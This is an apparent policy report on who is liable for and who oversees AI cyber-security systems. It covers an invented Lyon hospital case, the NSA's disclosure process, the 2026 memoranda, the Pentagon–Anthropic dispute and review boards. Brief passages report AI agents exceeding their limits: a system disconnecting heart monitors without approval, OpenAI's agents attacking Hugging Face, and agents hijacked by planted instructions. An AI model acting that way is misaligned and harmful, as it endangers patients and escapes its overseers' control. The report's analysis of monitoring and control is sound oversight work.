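The records show three mistakes. The hospital had put the ward computer on the list of machines that the system could disconnect without approval. The security firm had forgotten to load the schedule of maintenance transfers. The AI company had updated its model without warning that the new version was quicker to recommend disconnection.

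Some invented figures show how much the choice of rule matters. The patient's claim is worth $2 million, and the hospital loses another $500,000 on cancelled operations and repairs. The security firm's contract with the hospital limits what it owes the hospital to $300,000, and its contract with the AI company limits what it can recover from that company to $50,000. A court might divide the fault 50% to the hospital, 40% to the security firm and 10% to the AI company.

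| Rule | AI company pays | Security firm pays | Hospital pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient sues only the hospital, and the contract limits apply | $50,000 | $250,000 | $2,200,000 |
| Developer strictly liable for the injury, and the contract limits apply to the rest | $2,050,000 | $250,000 | $200,000 |
| All losses shared by fault, with no contract limits | $250,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,250,000 |

Under the contracts, the hospital pays 88% of the total although it was only half at fault. Strict liability makes the AI company pay 82%, although it didn't know what the computer was for. Splitting the total by fault matches the mistakes best, but only because there are records of them. Without the saved model versions, for example, nobody could show that the update had made a difference.

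If the hospital is in Lyon and the security firm put the service on the market after 9 December, the patient can use the EU's new rules. She could claim against the security firm as the maker of the product and perhaps against the AI company as the maker of a component. She would still have to show a defect. A single false alarm might not be enough, because people expect some from a detection system. A defect seems much easier to show if the system cuts off heart monitors without warning the nurses. The hospital could not recover its own $500,000 under these rules and would have to rely on its contract.

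All three organisations should have to explain their part. The hospital should tell the patient what happened without waiting to find out who will pay, and the two companies should give investigators the logs and model versions.

Probably no crime was committed, because nobody meant to disconnect the monitors wrongly. A health regulator might fine the hospital if managers had ignored a warning about the list. The analyst on duty should not be punished for failing to stop an action that the system took without her approval. If the action had required her approval, and she had given it as one of 340 requests that shift, the managers who designed her job would be more responsible than she would.

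## What limits apply when governments use these systems themselves?

Records and lawsuits can help settle who was to blame for an accident at a hospital, but they are much harder to use against an intelligence agency, which can keep its operations secret even from the people those operations harm. Limits on a government's own use of AI security systems therefore depend heavily on its internal rules, and on whether Congress, the courts or the companies that supply the models can enforce other rules.

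### One agency, several jobs

The NSA has at least four jobs that involve these systems, and they pull in different directions.

| The NSA's job | What would help it most |
|---|---|
| Deciding which new AI models count as covered frontier models | Early access to every strong model |
| Defending military and intelligence networks | Quick repair of every flaw |
| Spying on foreign governments and groups | Flaws that nobody else knows about |
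| Running the process that decides which flaws to disclose | A fair hearing for both sides |

The NSA's director has also usually led US Cyber Command, which attacks enemy networks.

Suppose the NSA tests an unreleased model, and the model finds a flaw in a patient-record program. The agency's cyber-defense staff would want to tell the program's maker, but its spies might want to use the flaw against a foreign military hospital that runs the same program. If the agency keeps the flaw secret, hospitals in Ohio and Lyon that use the program stay exposed without knowing it.

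Keeping these jobs together makes some sense, because people who break into networks know what defenders should fix first, and few people have the necessary skills. Britain also combines them, since the NCSC is part of GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency. Splitting the NSA would not remove the conflict, because someone would still have to choose between repairing a flaw and using it, but it would force the two sides to argue in front of someone outside the agency.

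### Repair a flaw or keep it?

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. ("Equities" are the interests that different agencies have in a flaw.) The White House published a charter for the process in November 2017, six months after the WannaCry ransomware attack showed the harm that keeping a flaw secret can do. The NSA had reportedly used a flaw in Windows for more than five years before telling Microsoft. Hackers obtained and published the NSA's exploit, and others built it into WannaCry, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, but many computers didn't have it.

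Under the charter, an agency that learns of a new flaw submits it with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The NSA acts as secretariat and notifies the other agencies, which have five working days to respond. If they cannot agree, a board drawn from ten departments and agencies decides, by majority vote if necessary. The board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage the flaw could do, how likely others are to find it and how useful it is for spying or police work. If the board chooses disclosure, the government normally tells the maker within seven working days. If it keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year.

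In 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws this way, ten of which it had withheld in earlier years. It did not publish how many it was still withholding.

AI could overwhelm this process. If government models found 5,000 new flaws a year, each agency would have to answer about 20 notices every working day. If agencies disagreed about only 2% of them, the board would have 100 disputes a year, or about eight at each monthly meeting. The board might be able to decide that many, but probably not very carefully.

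AI also weakens the case for keeping flaws secret. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, estimated in 2017 that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of secret flaws each year. A Harvard study put the figure at 15–20%. Both estimates were made before AI could find such flaws. The rate may now be much higher, since two companies independently found the PHP flaws of October 2026, one of them using a publicly available model.

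A sensible change would be for the government to automatically disclose any flaw that a publicly available model can find, since attackers can probably find it too. The board could then focus on the few flaws that an agency wants to keep secret. The government would also need to send a proposed patch with each report, because maintainers already have thousands of unrepaired flaws reported by Anthropic. And it should stop using a flaw once it has decided to disclose it, because otherwise the NSA would benefit from delays in fixing it.

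The charter also exempts flaws covered by agreements with companies or foreign partners. If an AI company lends the government a model on condition that the model's findings stay confidential, some of those findings might never reach the board. Britain's published process has a different safeguard. The head of the NCSC chairs the committee that settles the hardest cases.

### The June memoranda

President Trump signed two memoranda on AI and national security systems in June 2026. The first, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and gives them 120 days to speed up buying from several suppliers. It also requires them to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge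 and approval.

This takes away a power that AI companies have over most customers. The supplier can suspend the hospital's account overnight, for example. The military has a stronger claim than the hospital to a clause preventing this, because people could die if a system stops working in combat. But a company that cannot switch a system off cannot stop a government from misusing it, or quickly correct a dangerous fault.

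Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. They can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each exception to two presidential advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not require them to tell Congress or the public.

The safeguards in Trump's memorandum include testing, a ban on using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance, and personal responsibility for commanders and agency heads. The surveillance ban adds little because it covers only surveillance that was already illegal. Nobody can enforce the memorandum in court.

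EPIC, an American privacy group, objects mainly to Trump's removal of earlier limits on AI use. A framework published with President Biden's earlier memorandum had prohibited some uses of AI, listed others that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum precautions. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) points out that NSPM-11 contains no replacement for that framework. It also criticises the memorandum's reference to the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional protections cover many noncitizens too.

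The administration argues that the old rules slowed adoption and left the military dependent on single suppliers. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the people using the systems now answer to the president, who answers to voters. Two former officials were less alarmed than EPIC. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, who worked on military AI policy at the Pentagon under Biden, finds more continuity than change, but he doubts that people will trust this White House to follow its own words.

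EPIC wrote its criticism four days after Trump signed, before some replacement rules were due. Trump gave officials 90 days to write a policy for AI in national security systems. The policy must be as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies, which require precautions for high-impact uses. Trump also ordered a classified annex. EPIC's criticism would be weaker if the policy restored specific limits, but the public cannot judge any limits that appear only in the annex.

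The second memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which Trump signed on 12 June, concerns the security of the networks themselves. The NSA's director can order any agency to take lawful action to protect a national security system from a serious threat, even if a contractor runs the system. The NSA can also examine these systems for weaknesses but must tell the agency's chief information officer first, which is a useful check against secret monitoring of other departments. CISA, which protects civilian networks, can only recommend an adviser to the committee that sets the rules.

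NSPM-11 also asks the NSA to help write standard tests for AI used in national security. The same agency defends the networks and uses these kinds of system for spying.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The ban on suppliers disabling systems followed a dispute over which uses a supplier may forbid. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

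In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies have bought people's location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. An AI system might follow millions of those people, far more than the few an analyst can follow.

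The department believed that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. It also worried that Claude might fail when soldiers needed it. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had raised concerns about Claude's use in an overseas operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei said the company had never objected to particular operations.

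On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would label it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth said defence contractors could not do business with it at all.

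Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, under two separate laws. Three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Meanwhile the military kept using Claude to choose targets in Iran, mainly through a Palantir targeting system (Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*).

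Because Hegseth had used two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and they disagreed.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law used against Anthropic | A defence procurement law about risks from an "adversary" | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers "any person" |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
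| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's only justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. The government had dropped its main claim, that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin said the department could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic for its criticism.

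The D.C. Circuit's decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate" in a law that covers the risk of someone manipulating a product to disrupt how it works. Anthropic said Congress had meant sabotage. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for a 2–1 majority, held that training a model to refuse tasks also counts, even if the company has "noble intentions". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, saying Congress wanted to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds in safety limits, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

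The majority's evidence that Claude would refuse in practice seems thin. In one example, Claude had refused some researchers' questions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic fixed the problem. Lin found that the limits in the military's version existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the department used the model. However, Anthropic trains every version, and a department that cannot inspect the training has to rely on the company's account of it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court also relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to supply updates.

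On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018. Unless it agrees, defence contractors cannot use Claude in their work for the department. If the hospital's security firm also protected an American military hospital, it would need a different model there.

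On 20 November the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development, although RedState's account of the case says the company allowed it.

### May a supplier limit a democratic government?

Voters cannot remove the head of an AI company as they can a president, so a company that supplies the military and keeps a say over its operations has power without that accountability. AFPI, a think tank that is close to the administration and supported it in court, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but should not expect to embed itself in military systems and keep a "private veto over lawful operations". The problem would grow if several suppliers set different limits and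 a commander had to remember which model would help with which mission.

One argument for the supplier is that governments have to follow contracts too. If the department dislikes Anthropic's terms, it can buy from someone else, and Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Anthropic also knows more than the department about where its model fails. If a manufacturer warns that a helicopter cannot fly safely in ice, an air force should treat the warning as safety information, not as an attempt to command its pilots.

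MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former security officials, who served under presidents of both parties, said in October that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the department disliked could lead to a designation. They also warned that the government could lose access to advanced models.

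The helicopter comparison works better for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons rested largely on what Claude could reliably do, so better models might remove it. But a model might be very good at mass surveillance, so the limit on surveillance is partly a political judgement. Anthropic has no special authority to make such judgements for the country, but it also has no duty to help with everything Congress has not yet banned.

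A supplier should probably be allowed to set limits openly before the government buys, but not to enforce them by surprise during an operation. A court can settle a contract dispute, but if a model refuses to work in the middle of an attack, there is no time to resolve the disagreement. The government may refuse the terms and choose another supplier, but it should not then bar the company from unrelated business, as Hegseth tried to do.

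This would not protect the public very well, because a government can usually find a supplier with fewer scruples. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other AI and technology companies for its classified networks. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the NSA, therefore wants Congress to write the limits on surveillance into law. A law would apply to every supplier and to models the government builds itself. Such a law matters particularly for AI security systems, because a system that searches network records for intruders could also search them for a journalist's sources.

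### What is known about the NSA and Mythos

The government has treated Anthropic's strongest security models separately from the rest of the dispute. In May, Michael said on the record that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" which officials were handling across the government. Lin found in August that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in several sensitive areas.

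Other claims rest on press reports. Axios reported in April that the NSA had Mythos Preview. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* cites June reports that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive operations. It gives no targets or results, and does not say how much the model did without a person's approval. Such use would not necessarily have broken Anthropic's rules, because its terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations.

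If the reports are right, the NSA, part of the Department of War, was using a model from a company the department had labelled a risk. This may not have broken the removal order, which gave staff until early September. NSPM-11 also allows exceptions for critical missions. But nothing public shows whether the NSA needed or received one, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rules limited it.

### Private companies that hack for the government

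In August 2026 Trump ordered a programme that will let authorised companies carry out online surveillance and disruptive operations against foreign criminal groups. The hospital is still not allowed to break into a server to delete its stolen files, but a company working for the government under this programme might be.

The target can be any foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against the US government, Americans or American interests, unless it is an institutional part of a foreign government or wholly directed by one. Officials should assume that a group is a permitted target unless intelligence agencies clearly show such a connection. This makes it easier to act against ransomware gangs, which often have vague ties to a state. But it also leads to more operations when intelligence is weak, which is when officials should be more cautious. A company could attack a gang that turns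 out to work for Russian intelligence, and Russia might treat that as an attack by the United States.

The government must control and oversee the programme's operations. An operation is prohibited if it is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to reach the level of force that international law treats as an armed attack. Applying these limits requires predicting an operation's effects, which is hard when a gang's server might also run a clinic's appointments.

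The memorandum does not exclude AI agents, according to a Just Security article that proposes eight safeguards for using them. Before an operation, officials would test each system on a realistic simulated network, certify it and tell Congress why, build in a way to stop it, and choose a narrower set of targets. During the operation, they would monitor the system in real time and keep records that nobody can alter. Afterwards, they would report to Congress any operation that exceeded its limits, and companies that were reckless or broke their contracts would face stronger penalties.

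The narrower target list seems the most valuable of these because it would still help if the technical controls failed, as OpenAI's did in July. Stopping an agent also takes time, and the agent may do the damage before it is stopped.

The proposals do less for bystanders harmed by an operation. If an agent shuts down the clinic's server by mistake, Congress might receive a report while the clinic knows only that its computers have stopped working. The government could require the company to tell the clinic's national cyber agency within a day or two, without revealing how the operation worked, and could set aside money for repairs. The clinic would struggle to win compensation on its own, because it would have to prove who attacked it and the evidence would probably be classified.

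## Which institutions could oversee these systems?

The clinic whose server a government contractor shut down by mistake would probably never see the evidence. An outside body with the right powers might be able to examine it on the clinic's behalf. Five tests help to judge whether a body could do this kind of work:

- Independence: the people under review cannot choose, pay, silence or dismiss the reviewer.
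- Access: the reviewer can examine the model and the records of what it did, even if the owner objects.
- Skill: the reviewer's staff can run their own tests and understand the results.
- Power: the reviewer can compel answers or stop a system.
- Publication: the public learns what the reviewer found.

These tests can conflict. An evaluator who works inside an AI company may see a lot, but the company usually sets the conditions. Someone with a security clearance can read classified records but cannot publish most of them.

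It also matters which of the five powers of control an oversight body can check. For example, a laboratory that tests models won't find out whether a hospital has allowed a model to disconnect its heart monitors.

The table covers existing bodies and ones that companies have promised. It describes the two American review boards as they were when they had enough members to operate.

| Body | Independence | Access | Skill | Power | Publication | Powers of control it can check |
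|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Weak | By agreement | Good, but few staff | None | Mostly halted for model tests | Inspecting |
| UK AISI | Fair | By agreement | Strong | None | Strong | Inspecting |
| European Commission's AI Office | Fair | Legal right | Still growing | Strong | Limited | Holding the model, admitting users, stopping |
| Auditors hired by AI companies | Weak | Set by contract | Varies | None | Usually up to the company | Mainly holding the model |
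| Evaluators embedded in AI companies | Weak | Potentially the best | Strong | None | Set by contract | Holding the model, inspecting |
| Japan's commission | Strong | Legal right | Unproven | Strong | Yearly report | Granting data and authorising actions, for government only |
| US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Strong on paper | Legal right | Strong on privacy | Advice only | Strong | Granting data, for counterterrorism only |
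| US Cyber Safety Review Board | Mixed | Voluntary | Strong | None | Strong | Inspecting, after an incident |

### Government testers

CAISSI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). If a specialist costs $300,000 a year with overheads, this budget would pay for 33 people and leave almost nothing for computers. OpenAI spends more than CAISSI's annual budget every 20 days searching its old agent records. CAISSI can borrow some expertise through a testing taskforce, which draws on the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the NSA, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

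The centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April the government hired one and fired him within days. His successor left after a few months. Associated Press says he resigned, but a letter from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) cites reports that the White House ousted both men. The head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, is now also the centre's acting director.

In June, officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented Executive Order 14409, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Commerce Department had also deleted a web page about its agreement to test models from Microsoft, Google and xAI, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*.

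Members of both parties objected to the halt. In a letter to two White House officials, released on 30 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd noted that the centre had publicly compared Chinese models with American ones and reported security flaws (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*; Senator Budd's office, 2026). Staying silent might protect some secrets about American models, but when the models are Chinese it mostly deprives American buyers of a warning.

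Despite the halt, the centre worked with UK AISI on the evaluation of Kimi K3, and in October it published guidance with the NSA and CISA on handling AI incidents. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls the guidance the government's most detailed advice on securing the sealed environments where companies test models. So CAISSI still advises companies on how to test, but the public hears little about how American models perform.

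Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Supporters think closer ties could bring it more influence and money. They may be right about the money, but an informal arrangement leaves no record of who asked for a finding to change. The White House could reduce this problem by putting all its comments on draft findings in writing and letting an inspector general read them.

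CAISI had a conflict of interest from the time the Commerce Department set it up in its current form in 2025. Secretary Howard Lutnick said it would "evaluate and enhance" American AI innovation, and it was also to be the industry's main point of contact in government. Staff who are supposed to help an industry succeed may hesitate to publish a damaging test result, even if nobody tells them to withhold it.

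UK AISI's formal position is not much better. It belongs to a government department that also tries to attract AI investment, and a minister could order it to stop publishing. In practice it has published a lot, including results that embarrassed it. Its report on Zero Energy disclosed a mistake in the router's set-up and included results that contradicted its own forecast. This is some evidence that nobody edits its findings to make them look better. UK AISI does worse on access, since it relies on the goodwill of companies and, as this autumn's dispute showed, of the US government.

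Both bodies also face a technical problem. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that older testing methods check only the final result and can miss a serious mistake along the way. An agent that stopped ransomware at a hospital might pass the test even if it also disconnected the laboratory for an hour. Testers need to review every step, which takes much more time than scoring the result.

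### The EU's regulators

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and does so mostly through its AI Office. It can demand documents, restrict a model, and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. A panel of scientists can also alert it to a risk. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No other body in the table has comparable power over the companies that hold the models.

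However, the Act covers security systems in a customer's network much less fully. It sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, including safety components in some critical infrastructure, but according to an explanatory passage, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

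Other regulators cover part of this gap. Under the NIS2 directive, national authorities can inspect many hospitals and the firms that manage their security. They can also order an audit, which the organisation normally has to pay for. But their job is to check whether the hospital manages its risks, and they have no general power to make an AI company explain its model.

The wrongful shutdown in Lyon involved three mistakes. A NIS2 inspector could find that the hospital had put the ward computer on the wrong list and that the security firm had not loaded the maintenance schedule. The AI Office could ask the AI company about the model update. Neither regulator would see all three mistakes unless they shared evidence, and the AI Office might not open a case over harm to one patient. The health regulator would be most likely to investigate the injury, but it may have nobody who can test a model.

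### Who pays the auditor?

Several American measures rely on private auditors. Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers of frontier models to have outside audits. California's AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would make auditors enrol with a state agency and give the public a way to report misconduct, but it would not require anyone to have an audit. The original version of another California bill, SB 813, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits.

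One weakness of SB 813's approach is that strict certifiers will lose customers to lenient ones if developers can choose between them. A wrongly issued certification would then make it harder for a bad model's victims to sue. The attorney general could withdraw a certifier's approval, but probably only after the harm had occurred.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, promising internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to supervise safety. Nobody can enforce these promises in court. The companies have since given dates for keeping them, but the Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

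Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies. Amodei made the commitment in September, and Altman pledged to match it. An embedded evaluator could watch a dangerous test as it happens, whereas an auditor who visits once a year sees only the records. Such an evaluator might have helped OpenAI recognise its agents' attack on Hugging Face sooner.

But the companies can limit what these evaluators see or stop using them, as the Associated Press points out. An evaluation firm with two or three big customers will be wary of offending one of them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a technology and civil rights group, asked what role remains for government testing if companies hire their own evaluators. One useful role would be to check the evaluators' work.

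An experiment in India suggests that changing who pays auditors can make their reports more accurate. Factories in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For some of these factories, Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state regulator to assign auditors at random, pay them a fixed fee from a central fund and send other staff to repeat some of the measurements. In their 2013 paper, they reported that these auditors were 80% less likely than those under the existing rules to wrongly say that a factory met the pollution standard. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution.

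The researchers made several changes at once, so the result does not show how much the source of the money mattered on its own. Remeasuring smoke from a chimney is also easier than repeating an assessment of a model's safety. Still, AI regulators could copy the design. If the six companies in the accord each paid $5 million a year into a fund, they would raise $30 million a year, three times CAISSI's budget. A public body could then assign the auditors, rotate them and repeat a sample of their tests.

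An auditor also needs a sensible definition of what to look for. The October guidance recommends independent external auditors but concentrates on agents that act without instruction. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, this excludes actions caused by instructions an attacker has planted. The distinction helps researchers tell whether an agent misbehaved by itself, but a hospital would need an audit that covers both kinds of action, because a hijacked agent could disconnect just as many computers.

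### Japan's active cyber defence law

A law that Japan's parliament passed in May 2025 lets officials collect communications data to detect serious cyberattacks, and lets the police and armed forces disable attackers' servers. An independent five-member commission must approve much of this in advance. The law isn't specifically about AI, but the same limits would apply if officials used AI to sort the data or carry out an operation.

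Officials can collect data in three main ways:

| Communications | Main condition | Commission's approval | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those of an organisation that agrees, such as a power company | A written agreement | Not needed in advance | Set by the agreement |
| Those passing through Japan between other countries | A suspected link to serious attacks that officials cannot investigate well in another way | Needed | Six months, renewable |
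| Those between Japan and another country | Grounds to connect them with a particular attack | Needed | Three months, renewable |

The government may not analyse communications that stay within Japan. Software must first pick out technical information that seems relevant to an attack, such as internet addresses, commands and times, and delete everything else. Officials should therefore never read the text of an email. This is close to the rule suggested for the hospital, where the system reads activity records by default but not content.

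It still requires a lot of trust in the filtering software. If someone sets the filter too broadly, it will keep information about many innocent people, and they will have no way of knowing. The commission can inspect how officials handle the data, but it needs staff who can examine the filter as well as the paperwork. This kind of collection will also miss attacks that travel only between Japanese computers, so attackers have a reason to hijack a server in Japan.

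Specially designated police officers may disable a server in an emergency. They must have found that it is being used in an attack, or have good reason to suspect it, and delay could cause serious harm to people or property. They can tell the server's administrator to fix the problem or fix it themselves, for example by deleting the attacker's program. If the server is abroad, they must first consult the foreign minister.

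The prime minister can also order the armed forces to help the police against a highly organised foreign attack on important systems, when the operation needs the forces' special skills. The armed forces then work under limits similar to those on the police.

In either case, the commission must normally approve the operation first. If there is no time, officials can act and notify it afterwards. This exception makes sense, but AI attacks may nearly always require an urgent response. If officials used the exception for 90 operations out of 100, the commission would review most operations only after they had finished. To limit this, the commission could approve certain kinds of action beforehand, as the hospital's managers do, and publish how often officials use the exception.

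Approval in Tokyo also doesn't settle whether an operation is lawful in the country where the server is. The Japanese government has argued that international law can permit such operations when they are necessary, but the other country may disagree. The commission doesn't protect the server's innocent owner very well either, since the owner has no part in its proceedings.

The commission is more independent than most bodies in the table. The prime minister appoints its members with the consent of both houses of parliament, and it has the same strong legal status as Japan's competition and privacy regulators. It must report to parliament every year and publish a summary. Legislators amended the bill to say more about what the report must contain and to state that officials must respect the secrecy of communications.

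Japan is introducing the system in stages. A new National Cybersecurity Office began work in July 2025. The government has set 1 October 2026 as the date it will start disabling attackers' servers, and it plans to start collecting communications data without consent by late 2027. Until that collection starts, officials have to identify hostile servers mainly from other sources, such as victims, companies and allied governments. The best evidence of the commission's independence would be how often it refuses requests, but it is too early to judge that.

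A hospital in Osaka would get only limited help. The law's cooperation rules focus on 15 infrastructure sectors, such as electricity, water and finance, and the 2025 list did not include health care. The police could still disable a server that was attacking the hospital. The commission would check whether the police acted properly, but not what the hospital's own AI system did.

The American government itself oversees the operations in its programme for private companies that hack foreign criminals, while officials in Japan usually need the consent of people who do not work for them.

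### The American boards that lost their members

The United States has had two independent review boards with relevant experience. One is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Congress made an independent agency in 2007 to check whether counterterrorism programmes respect people's rights. It has five members, no more than three from one party, and can read classified records. Its detailed public reports on surveillance showed that a board can explain a secret programme without revealing whom the programme targets.

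The privacy board can only give advice, and its authority is limited to counterterrorism. If the NSA used an AI system to look for Chinese spies in network records, the board might have no authority to review it.

In January 2025, President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members. That left one member, too few for the board to open new investigations or issue reports as a board. Two of them sued, and a judge ruled in May that the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold. The board and the law that created it remained, but the board could no longer do most of its work.

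The Cyber Safety Review Board had less protection. It was created on President Biden's 2021 order and brought officials and private experts together to study major cyber incidents. In its 2024 report on how Chinese hackers got into American officials' email, the board blamed avoidable errors at Microsoft and criticised the company's security culture. The board could not demand evidence, so it relied on Microsoft's cooperation. Some of its members worked for Microsoft's competitors and had to stay out of cases where they had a conflict of interest.

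The Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025, along with those of its other advisory committees. The board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that broke into American telephone companies. With the dismissals, the companies' customers lost their best chance of a full public account of the break-ins.

A president who dislikes a review board can therefore stop it from working without abolishing it. Fixed terms help only if courts enforce them. A better safeguard might be to make the government depend on the board's approval. Suppose a law let an agency use AI to search Americans' network records only with a board's approval, renewed every six months. If the president removed the members, the agency would lose its permission when the six months ended. Officials would therefore have a reason to keep the board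 running, which they don't have when a board only gives advice. Japan's approval requirement has some of this effect.

Congress could also misuse this arrangement by refusing to confirm new members in order to close a useful programme. The law could reduce that risk by letting members stay until their successors take office.

### Proposals for new overseers

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October, proposes that governments require four groups to secure the systems they control: developers, companies that host models, organisations that offer them to others, and users. This would cover more of the five powers than most proposals do, because it includes the security firm and the hospital as well as the AI company. The plan also supports stronger public bodies to test models before release and back independent assessments.

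Spreading duties widely would benefit OpenAI because its customers would share the burden. But OpenAI's incidents in 2026 came mostly from its own training and tests, and no customer could have prevented those. The strictest requirements should therefore fall on developers.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that, under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and applies it. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and skilled staff. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they would not depend on money from the developers.

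This would make assessors more skilled and more independent of AI companies. It would do less to make them independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. A centre that depends on defence contracts may be reluctant to tell the NSA that its standard is wrong, and Anthropic might not expect the centre to be neutral during the dispute. An assessor who reported to Congress as well as the department would be more convincing.

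The federation's other, simpler idea is for NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A security firm that protects hospitals, for example, could then see whether it qualified. Published criteria would limit the power to decide who gets access without revealing anything about the classified tests.

*Converging Risks* (2026), an earlier report by the Federation of American Scientists, is about how organisations use AI. For high-risk uses, including cyber operations, it recommends independent review, audit logs, tests of how people work with the system, and stricter approval as the risk rises. These measures would cover the power to authorise actions, which most proposals about models leave out.

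Another proposal, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is for the government to treat AI as a critical infrastructure sector and put CISA in charge of its cyber security. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reports that this would open the way to services such as threat intelligence and help after an attack, often for free. A former Homeland Security official predicted that agencies would fight over who would lead. CISA would help companies more than inspect them, which might make them more willing to share information, but it would not gain the power to stop a dangerous system.

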